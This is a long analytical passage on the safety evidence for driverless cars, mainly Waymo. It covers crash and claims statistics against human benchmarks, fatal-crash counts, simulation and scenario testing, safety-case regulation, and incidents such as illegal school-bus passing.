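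The second check uses insurance claims. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo staff to compare liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. A claim usually means that somebody blames the insured driver, so claims reflect fault more closely than crash rates do. They also avoid the gaps in police data. The study is less independent than the IIHS study because Waymo staff helped to write it, but the errors in the two studies should be largely different, and both find large reductions.

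### Which drivers, and which roads?

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), Zipper, a transport writer and a fellow at MIT, collects objections from several researchers who question whether these comparisons are fair. The objections differ a good deal in strength.

One objection is that Waymo should have to beat sober, attentive drivers, not average ones. No one has measured the crash rate of such careful drivers, but Waymo's data show how low it would have to be. To match even the upper end of the interval for Waymo's serious-crash rate, they would need a rate 85% below average, and that would include crashes in which drunk drivers hit them. I would be surprised if they managed it.

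The average car is also older than a Waymo, and Koopman argues in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that newer cars give the company an advantage. The Swiss Re study tested this by separately comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, each only two percentage points smaller than in the main comparison. Newer cars have fewer claims, but this explains little of Waymo's lead.

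Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo has mostly driven on urban streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. But Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, and slower roads are not safer per mile. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that fatal crash rates across 50 American urban areas were on average 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. Liu's objection still has some merit, because "surface streets" include fast main roads that Waymo may use less than other drivers do, and weighting by location only partly corrects for this. The record is also very weak evidence of how Waymo's cars would perform on freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides freeway benchmarks, but Waymo says it has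 too few freeway miles to use them.

Time of day poses a similar problem, because Waymo's published benchmark doesn't adjust for it. The rate of fatal crashes per mile is 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as during weekday daytimes. The comparison therefore understates the taxis' relative safety if they do a larger share of their driving late at night than other drivers do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share.

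About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers. Koopman compares a robotaxi with a human-driven taxi, each carrying one passenger half the time. The taxi has an average of 1.5 people inside, including the driver, and the robotaxi has 0.5. Even if the two crashed equally often, he would expect a third as much harm to the people inside the robotaxi.

Empty cars do lower the injury figures. Jang found that somebody was hurt in 44% of the more severe driverless crashes when the car was occupied, but in only 28% of such crashes overall. Raising Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion, from 0.67 to about 1.05 per million miles, would still leave it 72% below the benchmark. This correction is rough because occupied and empty cars drive different routes, but the airbag figures support it. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag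 deployments is also 82%.

Both the mileage and the crash reports come from Waymo, although federal law requires the reports and the regulator can investigate gaps. Liu told Zipper that he had not seen any "unbiased, transparent analysis" and did not have the raw data. Waymo replied that its crash list and its mileage by location are public. The IIHS study appeared six months after Zipper's article. To hide an injury rate equal to the human one, Waymo would have to be overstating its miles more than fivefold or concealing more than 800 injury crashes. Small errors are quite possible, but errors that large would be very hard to hide.

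Zipper also worries that driverless cars could increase total harm by leading to more driving, even if they are safer per mile. If they were 20% safer but led to 30% more driving, crashes would rise by 4%. With Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, however, the number of injury crashes would rise only if more than five driverless miles replaced each mile of human driving. His argument is strongest against a company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers.

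### How many people have died?

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), which reviews federal crash reports, identifies three fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Arizona later that year, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. In Dallas in August 2026, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body then struck the side of a Waymo. The Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of the three. Soha's *SUV phóng nhanh qua ngã tư, đâm văng 2 xe taxi*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a crash in Phoenix on 16 November that may also prove fatal. An SUV sped into two stopped Waymos, and the SUV's driver was left in critical condition.

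Zipper's article quotes a simple calculation by Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley. After 127 million miles, Waymo had been in two fatal crashes, one per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. On this measure Waymo was slightly worse than the average driver.

This comparison has two problems. Two fatal crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The comparison also mixes units, because it counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes for Waymo but deaths for the country. The San Francisco crash involved at least six vehicles and killed one person, so it adds one death to the national total but would add one fatal crash to the record of each driver involved. By June 2026, Waymo's total mileage had more than doubled without another fatal crash, so the same calculation now gives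 one per 136 million miles, which is lower than the national rate.

A better test uses the local rates at which passenger vehicles are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets. Scanlon and colleagues' 2022 benchmarks provide these for three of Waymo's areas:

| Area | Waymo miles to June 2026 | Human rate, vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles | Number at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
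| Phoenix (Maricopa County) | 92.1 million | 24.2 | 2.2 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 39.5 | 3.3 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 23.5 | 1.6 |
| Total | 241.6 million | | 7.1 |

Waymo's cars had two fatal crashes, both in these areas. This excludes the Dallas crash, which happened later and in another city. A fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have a 2.8% chance of having two or fewer. That is enough to conclude, by the one-sided 95% standard of the RAND calculation, that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than local drivers. The result narrowly fails the two-sided standard that Waymo uses, because the upper end of the interval for two events is 7.2, slightly more than the number expected at the human rate.

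A result this close to the threshold depends on the assumptions behind it. San Francisco's rate is based on only 34 vehicles in a single year, and Waymo's mileage there covers the whole Bay Area. If those miles were only as dangerous as the ones in Los Angeles, the expected number would fall to 5.7 and the 2.8% would rise to 7%. Road deaths per mile also fell by about a tenth nationally between 2022 and 2024, and adjusting for this alone would raise the 2.8% to nearly 5%. Adding Austin and Atlanta at the national rate would lower the 2.8% to 2%.

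The seven includes blameless human drivers, such as those waiting in the same queue in San Francisco, so it isn't comparable to a claim that Waymo has caused no deaths.

The evidence on deaths weakly favours Waymo, whose rate could be anywhere from 3% of the human rate to slightly above it. The company says it lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it makes no separate claim about them in its data. I think that is right, though it may have enough miles before long. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that a fleet with a quarter of the national rate would need 560 million miles to show a difference, and one with half the rate would need 1.45 billion. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have more fatal crashes than the national average, so the distances there would be roughly 360 million and 930 million miles.

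Koopman has given much longer estimates. In an undated post, apparently from mid-2024, he wrote that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. He assumed that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without one. It was giving 50,000 paid rides a week at about six miles each, or 15.6 million miles a year.

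The calculation was correct for a fleet of that size, but the fleet grew much faster than he expected. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and drove another 100 million in the first half of 2026, about 13 times the pace he assumed. Together, that is nine-tenths of his 300 million miles, most of it driven since he wrote.

Waymo's cars have been in three fatal crashes, however, which by Koopman's benchmark raises the required mileage to 775 million. At its recent pace, Waymo would reach that around the end of 2028. Koopman has since suggested that clear comparisons will take around 2 billion miles, which is reasonable if one wants a fairly precise estimate or doubts that the cars are much safer than people. He dismissed Waymo's claim to be saving lives as "hype", which was fair in 2024, when the company had driven far too few miles to know. The claim is now plausible, but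 the fatality record alone does not prove it.

### Companies that publish no mileage

The same conclusions can't be drawn about Waymo's competitors. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and Scanlon and colleagues, in their paper on scientific consensus, say that only Waymo has released enough data for a rigorous analysis. They work for Waymo, but IIHS agrees that the other companies don't provide driverless mileage.

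IIHS found ten police-reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024 involving vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including vehicles with and without a human supervisor. That count can't be converted to a crash rate without knowing how many miles the vehicles drove. Their rate would be about the same as the human rate if they had driven 2.5 million miles, and about the same as Waymo's if they had driven 8 million.

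Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their rate, which couldn't be calculated without the missing denominator. Jang used a language model to classify written crash reports and compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human ones. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was between a fifth and just over half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Crashes in which one car turned across another's path also made up a smaller share. Even with Waymo excluded, the driverless cars in severe rear-end crashes were usually the ones struck, though the numbers were small.

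These findings interest engineers, but they can't be used to distinguish a safe company from a dangerous one, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix. The federal files can also mislead anyone comparing companies. Waymo records the driver of a driverless car as "none", whereas Cruise recorded a remote operator, so selecting only the crashes marked "none" gives 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. The number of vehicles towed is also a poor measure of severity, because companies often tow a car that is barely damaged but can no longer drive itself. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

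We also can't safely assume that other companies' cars are about as good as Waymo's, as Cruise's poor record in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* shows. IIHS wants the regulator to make every operator disclose its miles, and Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. Disclosure would suit Waymo, which already publishes the figures and looks good on them, but it would also take the other companies very little effort, since they already know how far their cars have driven.

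## What can scenario tests and simulation show before deployment?

When Waymo described its safety methods in October 2020, its cars had driven only 74,000 miles without a human driver, far too few to show whether they were safe. Developers in this position depend on scenario-based testing, in which they put the car through a chosen set of situations instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Some of these tests are done on closed tracks, but most are done in simulation, where collisions injure no one and a computer can repeat the same situation many times.

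### From a description to a pass mark

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to turn a description such as "a car in the next lane cuts in just ahead of the automated car" into a test. Most of the team works at the University of Michigan, which runs the Mcity test track. The team's leader, Henry Liu, also questioned Waymo's record in Zipper's article.

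The cut-in is reduced to two numbers: the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move sideways. The other car is assumed to hold its speed, follow a smooth curve into the lane and not react to the car behind it.

These two numbers determine how hard the automated car must brake. If it is closing on the other car at v metres per second with a gap of d metres, and brakes immediately, it needs a deceleration of at least

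v² / (2d)

With a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the required deceleration is 1.25 metres per second squared, which is gentle. At twice the closing speed it is 5, which is hard braking. If the car also takes half a second to react, it uses up half the gap before braking, and the required deceleration doubles to 10, roughly the most that good tyres can deliver on a dry road.

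Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the method to real software in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They took 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of recorded driving and compared the braking each combination of gap and speed would require with the braking human drivers had used. They left out trivial combinations, which need no more than the gentlest fifth of human braking, and impossible ones, which need harder braking than any driver in the data had managed. They chose 36 cases from the rest, most densely among the hardest. Each case runs three times because the software does not behave identically on every attempt, and the car fails if it collides in any of the 108 runs.

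The software was Autoware.Universe, an open-source system for Level 4 driving, and it passed the cut-in test without a collision. By the rule of three, 108 runs without a collision rule out only a crash probability above about 3% per run, and this bound assumes that repeats of the same case are independent. Liu and colleagues go further and certify the skill at 95% confidence, assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass others with nearly the same gap and speed. This is plausible for braking, where the difficulty changes smoothly, but software can also fail one case and pass others very similar to it. In the same study, Autoware.Universe got stuck in a roundabout only when another car was in one particular position relative to it.

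The pass mark also doesn't depend on how the car avoids the collision. Autoware.Universe over-reacted in 81% of the cut-in runs. Braking harder than necessary raises the risk of being hit from behind, but this test can't measure that risk because the scenario contains only two cars. Liu and colleagues therefore grade caution separately.

### Where the scenarios come from

Waymo identifies hazardous situations from human crash data, its own test driving and expert knowledge, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Crash records show which situations lead to injuries, but police reports rarely give the exact speeds and distances in the seconds before impact. Recorded driving provides those details and shows how often each situation occurs, but it contains few crashes. Experts can add situations that nobody has recorded, but they may overlook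 some.

Passing a scenario test shows only how a vehicle handles the kinds of scenario chosen. Liu and colleagues tested 14 skills, covering types of crash that make up 63.3% of those reported in the county around Mcity. The test left out the types that make up the rest. Adding unusual hazards might not help much. Liu and colleagues cite research in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

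ISO 34502, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for scenario-based testing, groups hazards by the part of driving they disturb: perceiving the surroundings, judging what other traffic will do, or controlling the vehicle. Low sun is a perception hazard, another vehicle cutting in is a traffic hazard, and ice is a control hazard.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a radar works as designed but the car brakes for a metal bridge overhead. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers look for weaknesses in the design and for conditions that would trigger them, then improve the system or restrict where it may drive. They test the known hazardous scenarios that remain. They must also show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low, which a catalogue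 of scenarios can't do because it contains only known ones.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an emergency-braking system that may brake for no reason. The benchmark is the distance human drivers cover per rear-end collision. Suppose a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 such collisions, or one per 2 million kilometres. By the rule of three, the system would need 6 million kilometres of road testing without a false alarm.

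The standard's example for unknown hazards therefore relies again on counting miles, which soon becomes impractical for a system that does all of the driving. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed ways of shortening such road tests, found substantial gaps in every one, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads. This conclusion went against the interests of the research's funder, Continental, a car-parts company that would benefit from shorter tests.

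### Making rare crashes common

A computer can simulate far more driving than a fleet can do, but waiting for rare crashes is slow even in simulation. Suppose close cut-ins occur once in 100,000 encounters with other vehicles, 1% of them end in a crash, and no other encounters do. The crash probability is then one in ten million per encounter. Estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, because the typical relative error is 1/√100. Ordinary simulated traffic would need about a billion encounters to produce that many.

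Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then weighting the results back to their natural frequency. If P(x) is the natural probability of situation x and q(x) is its probability in the simulation, the estimate from n runs is

crash probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

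If engineers make half of the simulated encounters close cut-ins, each close cut-in has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. In 20,000 runs there will be about 10,000 close cut-ins and 100 crashes. Multiplying 100 by 0.00002 and dividing by 20,000 gives the correct crash rate of one in ten million, with the same 10% error but one fifty-thousandth as many runs.

The saving depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Ordinary encounters in this simulation have a weight of about 2, so a crash in one of them counts 100,000 times as much as a crash in a close cut-in. Suppose a software bug causes a crash in one ordinary encounter in a million. The true crash probability is then eleven times as high, but the 10,000 ordinary runs have a 99% chance of containing no such crash. If they contain none, the estimate remains about one in ten million, with an apparent error of 10%.

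A longer simulation would eventually reveal the bug, but not a hazard that is missing from the model. If the simulator contains no flooded roads, they add nothing to the estimate, no matter how often they would wreck the car. Running more simulations narrows the margin of error around the wrong answer, and nothing in the output shows that the hazard is missing.

In traffic, unlike in this example, danger develops over a sequence of moves. At each moment, Liu and colleagues' simulator identifies the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash. For each move a vehicle could make, it multiplies the probability that a human driver would make that move by the chance that the move would lead to a collision with the automated car. It then makes the chosen vehicle's dangerous moves more frequent and lets the others drive naturally. The weight for the whole run is the product of the weights from every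 moment.

The testers treat the automated car's software as a black box, so they use a model of human driving in its place to estimate the chance of a collision. The search therefore concentrates on situations that would be dangerous for a human driver. It may undersample those that are difficult only for the software, which is the problem in the bug example.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to choose the dangerous moves. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its choices by trial and reward, but it learns little from ordinary traffic because almost nothing happens. The dense version removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. They then drove a real automated car among simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks, and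 reported that their method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

A speed-up of that size is believable, since even the simple cut-in example had a 50,000-fold speed-up. But this measures how quickly the method finds the crash rate in simulated traffic, not how close that rate is to the rate on real roads.

### A thousand times worse than human drivers

The fullest public demonstration of these methods is the Mcity assessment of Autoware.Universe, which took place mostly in a simulated copy of the Mcity test track. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 skill tests. The table shows five of the results.

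| Skill | Runs | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 108 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 150 | 0% | Pass |
| Make a left turn across oncoming traffic | 273 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming car that strays into the lane | 153 | 71% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 99 | 79% | Fail |

The software had only seven collisions in the left-turn test, but it hit the pedestrian away from the crosswalk in nearly four runs out of five. Both tests count equally as failures, so the score of 6 out of 14 is a poor guide to how dangerous the software is.

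Liu and colleagues also estimated a crash rate by importance sampling. The software drove about 3,500 laps of a route with traffic lights and roundabouts, which took 936 hours of computing. Its estimated rate was one crash every 332 miles. The human rate, from Michigan crash data, was one every 333,000 miles, so the software crashed about a thousand times as often.

Detecting a difference this large doesn't require a very accurate simulator. Even if the simulator exaggerated the software's crash rate tenfold, the software would still be a hundred times as dangerous as human drivers. The same simulator would not be accurate enough to certify a car that was 20% safer than human drivers, because a much smaller error would be enough to reverse that result.

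The test also found faults that nobody was looking for. The software got stuck in the roundabout, which the developers fixed after hearing about it. When it had right of way, it kept going even if an aggressive driver was clearly not going to stop. It also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car that was facing a red light, because it ignored traffic lights when predicting what other cars would do. Finding such faults before anyone gets hurt is useful even if the estimated crash rate is wrong.

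The simulator's human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data. Simulated drivers crash because they sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle or make some other mistake, and Liu and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the frequency of these mistakes until the simulated crashes resembled the real ones. The close match therefore mainly shows that the adjustment worked, though the researchers take it as confirmation of the simulator's realism. A stronger test would be to predict the crashes in a city whose data was not used in the adjustment.

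The simulation also gave the software the exact position of every road user instead of making it interpret data from cameras and other sensors. The estimated rate therefore excluded crashes caused by perception failures, such as not seeing a pedestrian at dusk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the gap between simulation and reality one of the most significant challenges in the field.

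Liu and colleagues also tested two real cars on the Mcity track. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving, a system that still needs human supervision, faced a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms and passed all ten cases. A car that fails a quarter of such cases could still pass ten in a row, and they present this test only as a demonstration. A Lincoln running Autoware.Universe drove among virtual cars and crashed in various ways, much as it had in the simulation. But, as in the simulation, it received exact positions instead of relying on its own sensors, so the comparison did not test the largest known gap between simulation and reality.

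### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has used simulation to study how its cars would have handled real crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operated. In each simulation, they replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo. They ran 91 simulations because some crashes allowed more than one substitution.

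In 52 of them, the Waymo replaced the vehicle that had started the conflict, and it avoided the crash every time. In the other 39, it replaced a vehicle that had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. The remaining three, in which another vehicle hit it from behind, were unchanged.

The perfect score as the initiator is the less informative result, because a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will avoid many fatal crashes without any unusual skill. The sample also contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal crashes that only an automated car would cause, like the one in October 2025 after a routing error left a Waymo stopped on a freeway.

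The 39 simulations as the responder are a better test of skill, but they need a benchmark because a different human driver might also have avoided some of those crashes. Waymo uses a model it calls NIEON, short for a "non-impaired" driver with "eyes always on the conflict". The modelled driver is sober, never looks away, and reacts to surprising behaviour by the other road user after a delay based on recorded human reactions.

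Scanlon and colleagues compared this model with Waymo's software in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (2022). In simulations of reconstructed crashes from Chandler, the attentive driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% of the collisions and reduced the risk by 93%.

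Most of the benefit therefore came from paying attention. The Waymo car's further advantage is encouraging but uncertain, because the difference between 62.5% and 75% of 16 crashes is only two crashes. The result also depends on how quickly the modelled driver reacts, since a slower driver would make the car look better, and Waymo developed both the car and the driver model.

Still, the attentive driver is a demanding standard, since no real person is attentive all the time. Applying it doesn't require a per-mile crash rate for attentive drivers, because the comparison puts both drivers in the same situation. Waymo now uses its model of an attentive driver as the pass mark in its collision-avoidance tests, which cover urgent situations that other road users create.

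*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* also argues that these simulations must represent what the car's sensors would detect, and criticises earlier methods that ignored perception or applied a simple correction for it. Waymo bases many of its simulations on sensor recordings from roads and test tracks, and creates fully synthetic simulations for other scenarios. Repeating enough track tests for every software release would take too long. Simulation has an advantage over road mileage because a company can run the same tests again before each release.

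### Do simulated results match the road?

The most convincing check would be to publish a predicted crash rate before a service opens and then compare it with the actual rate. None of the experiments above does this, although Waymo has now driven more than enough miles to make the comparison for injury crashes.

Waymo's road record gives some indirect support to the Chandler simulations. In the simulations, the only crashes that the Waymo neither avoided nor made less severe were those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Such crashes are also prominent in the road record. The simulations correctly predicted the kind of crash that would remain, but not how often it would happen.

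*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a program that generates crash scenarios based on real crashes, and tests how realistic the individual crashes are. The researchers compared generated and real crashes on drivers' reaction times, how hard they braked and the mix of sixteen crash types. They also divided each crash into four stages, from a driver forming an intention to the collision itself, and found that CrashSim reproduced the proportions of these stages better than competing methods. More realistic crashes make better tests, but even with perfectly realistic ones, engineers cannot calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles pass between crashes.

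Waymo's early safety data show how much can depend on a simulator's assumptions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all driven with a human ready to take over. Whenever the human took over, Waymo simulated what its software would have done if left in control. The paper lists 47 contacts between a Waymo and another vehicle, person or object, 29 of which happened only in simulation.

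Such a simulation starts with the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, then lets the software drive from there. But if the simulated car takes a different path from the real one, other drivers might react differently too, so the simulator has to generate new movements for them instead of using the recorded ones. If it models those drivers as braking promptly, it counts fewer collisions.

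Scenario tests can provide good evidence that a car handles the hazards its engineers have identified, and a clear failure is a strong reason not to deploy it. Engineers can use these tests to estimate the car's crash rate only if the simulation has the right hazards at the right frequencies, with realistic sensors and drivers. So far there is little public evidence that any simulator meets all these conditions closely enough to show whether a car is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than human drivers.

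### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Since no single test is enough, developers combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. As a small part of one, a developer might claim that the car handles cut-ins at least as well as an attentive driver on city streets with limits up to 35 miles per hour. The developer could support this with the 36 test cases, a larger simulation and track trials, but would also have to state the assumptions, such as that cut-ins in the new city resemble the recorded ones and that the simulated sensors fail about as often as real ones. A reviewer can then challenge each assumption separately.

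The leading standard is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, produced with Edge Case Research. Koopman, whose criticisms of Waymo's statistics appear above, was its principal author. The standard covers what a safety case should address but doesn't prescribe a design process or testing method. Its goal is an "acceptably safe" car, since all transport carries some risk.

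Waymo described a similar approach in 2020. Engineers analysed possible hazards in the hardware, the driving software and the running of the fleet, and tested the software on scenarios. They also ran "simulated deployments", in which new software drives through large amounts of recorded traffic, including uneventful traffic. A board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams resolved major safety issues. Each launch decision applied to a specific configuration of the system in a specific operational design domain. The car did not have to reach any single score, and the final decision relied partly on engineering judgement.

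This flexibility is sensible, because good evidence of one kind can compensate for the limits of another. But it also leaves room for optimism, and the company that wants to launch the car writes the argument. Liu and colleagues complain that the public still can't see most of the details of companies' testing. Without seeing the test cases, an outsider can't check whether the catalogue was demanding or whether someone removed the scenarios that the car kept failing.

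### The UN regulation is not yet in force

Regulators are adopting the same approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules require a manufacturer to show that its system drives at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

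The manufacturer must do this with a safety case based on simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The manufacturer must also have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life and show that its simulation tools are credible. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says the authorities review the safety case and check whether the chosen scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, record safety data and report significant events.

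The rules don't specify a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of miles. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to UN meeting records reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach doesn't assume that a fixed set of tests can cover every hazard, but different authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car. The requirement to monitor cars in service is important because it can expose hazards that were missing from every simulation.

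There are two legal texts. The UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, binds the countries that apply it under a 1958 agreement, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. Members of that agreement include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) identifies the parallel text as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It is a template under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China, and it has no effect in a country until that country writes it into its own rules.

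The legal process for the binding regulation takes longer than the month or so that UN News expected for the new framework to enter into force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation remains a draft during that time. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of the six months, around 30 January 2027.

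## What does a crash rate leave out?

Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, yet on 11 November 2026 California banned them from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Three cars had driven into a construction zone, and another had tried to get past highway patrol officers slowing traffic.

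Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they don't count toward its crash rate. The DMV could accept all of Waymo's figures and still impose the ban, because they don't measure the danger the DMV was worried about.

### Breaking the law without crashing

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had documented nine.

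Waymo gave the cause in its recall filing with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo's cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, some cars stopping for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November and knew of no collisions.

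The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless. Even if the passes were independent, 23 without a collision would only rule out a collision probability above about one in eight per pass, at 95% confidence.

Waymo also says it is safer than human drivers around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports the company's statement that people in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. That would be about 5,000 times in half a school year, a period in which Waymo's cars did so about two dozen times. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate if its cars made up about 0.5% of the traffic that met school buses.

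Nobody seems to have published Waymo's share of the driving in Austin, but we can estimate it roughly from mileage. At the national average, a city of a million people drives about 800 million miles a month. Waymo averaged about 1.7 million a month in Austin in the first half of 2026, and probably less before that, so its share was about 0.2%. On these figures, its cars did worse than local drivers. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, partly because it includes freeway driving, where there are few school buses to pass, but it doesn't support Waymo's claim.

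Correcting the software did not end the violations. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. Remote assistants are part of a driverless service, and their mistakes can matter as much as the software's.

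In November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations the regulator had identified came after the correction. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer and not every violation leads to a citation.

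Even when there is a crash, the rate records little about how the car behaved. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, and she had minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14. That comparison covers only what happened after the child appeared. Federal investigators are asking whether the car was driving appropriately for a school at drop-off time, when a careful person might already have slowed down. Crash statistics would count this as one injury crash at any of those speeds.

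Crash statistics may not show when a driverless car obstructs the emergency services. The highway patrol incident took place on Interstate 280 on 6 November, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The officers were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car slows every lane, often to protect people on the road ahead. If a driverless car delays an ambulance, the person harmed may be a patient several miles away. Counting such harm would require dispatch and medical records, and a judgement about what would have happened if the ambulance had arrived sooner.

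### New software, old miles

The school-bus fault first appeared with the August release, so Waymo's earlier mileage could not have revealed it. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) takes the strict view that the statistical evidence from past miles "will be invalidated as soon as changes are made to the code".

Most of the software usually stays the same from one release to the next, so a car with a good record is more likely to be safe after a small revision than a completely new car is. But the miles driven before the revision can't show how much worse it might be. Engineers have to judge that from what they changed and from tests of the new version. This is difficult, as the August release showed when a change to the car's predictions disrupted an older feature.

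How much could a new release prove by itself? In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 16.8 million miles a month. If a release stays on the road for one month, these are the numbers of crashes to expect:

| Outcome | At Waymo's past rate | At the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 11 | 63 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.2 | 3.5 |

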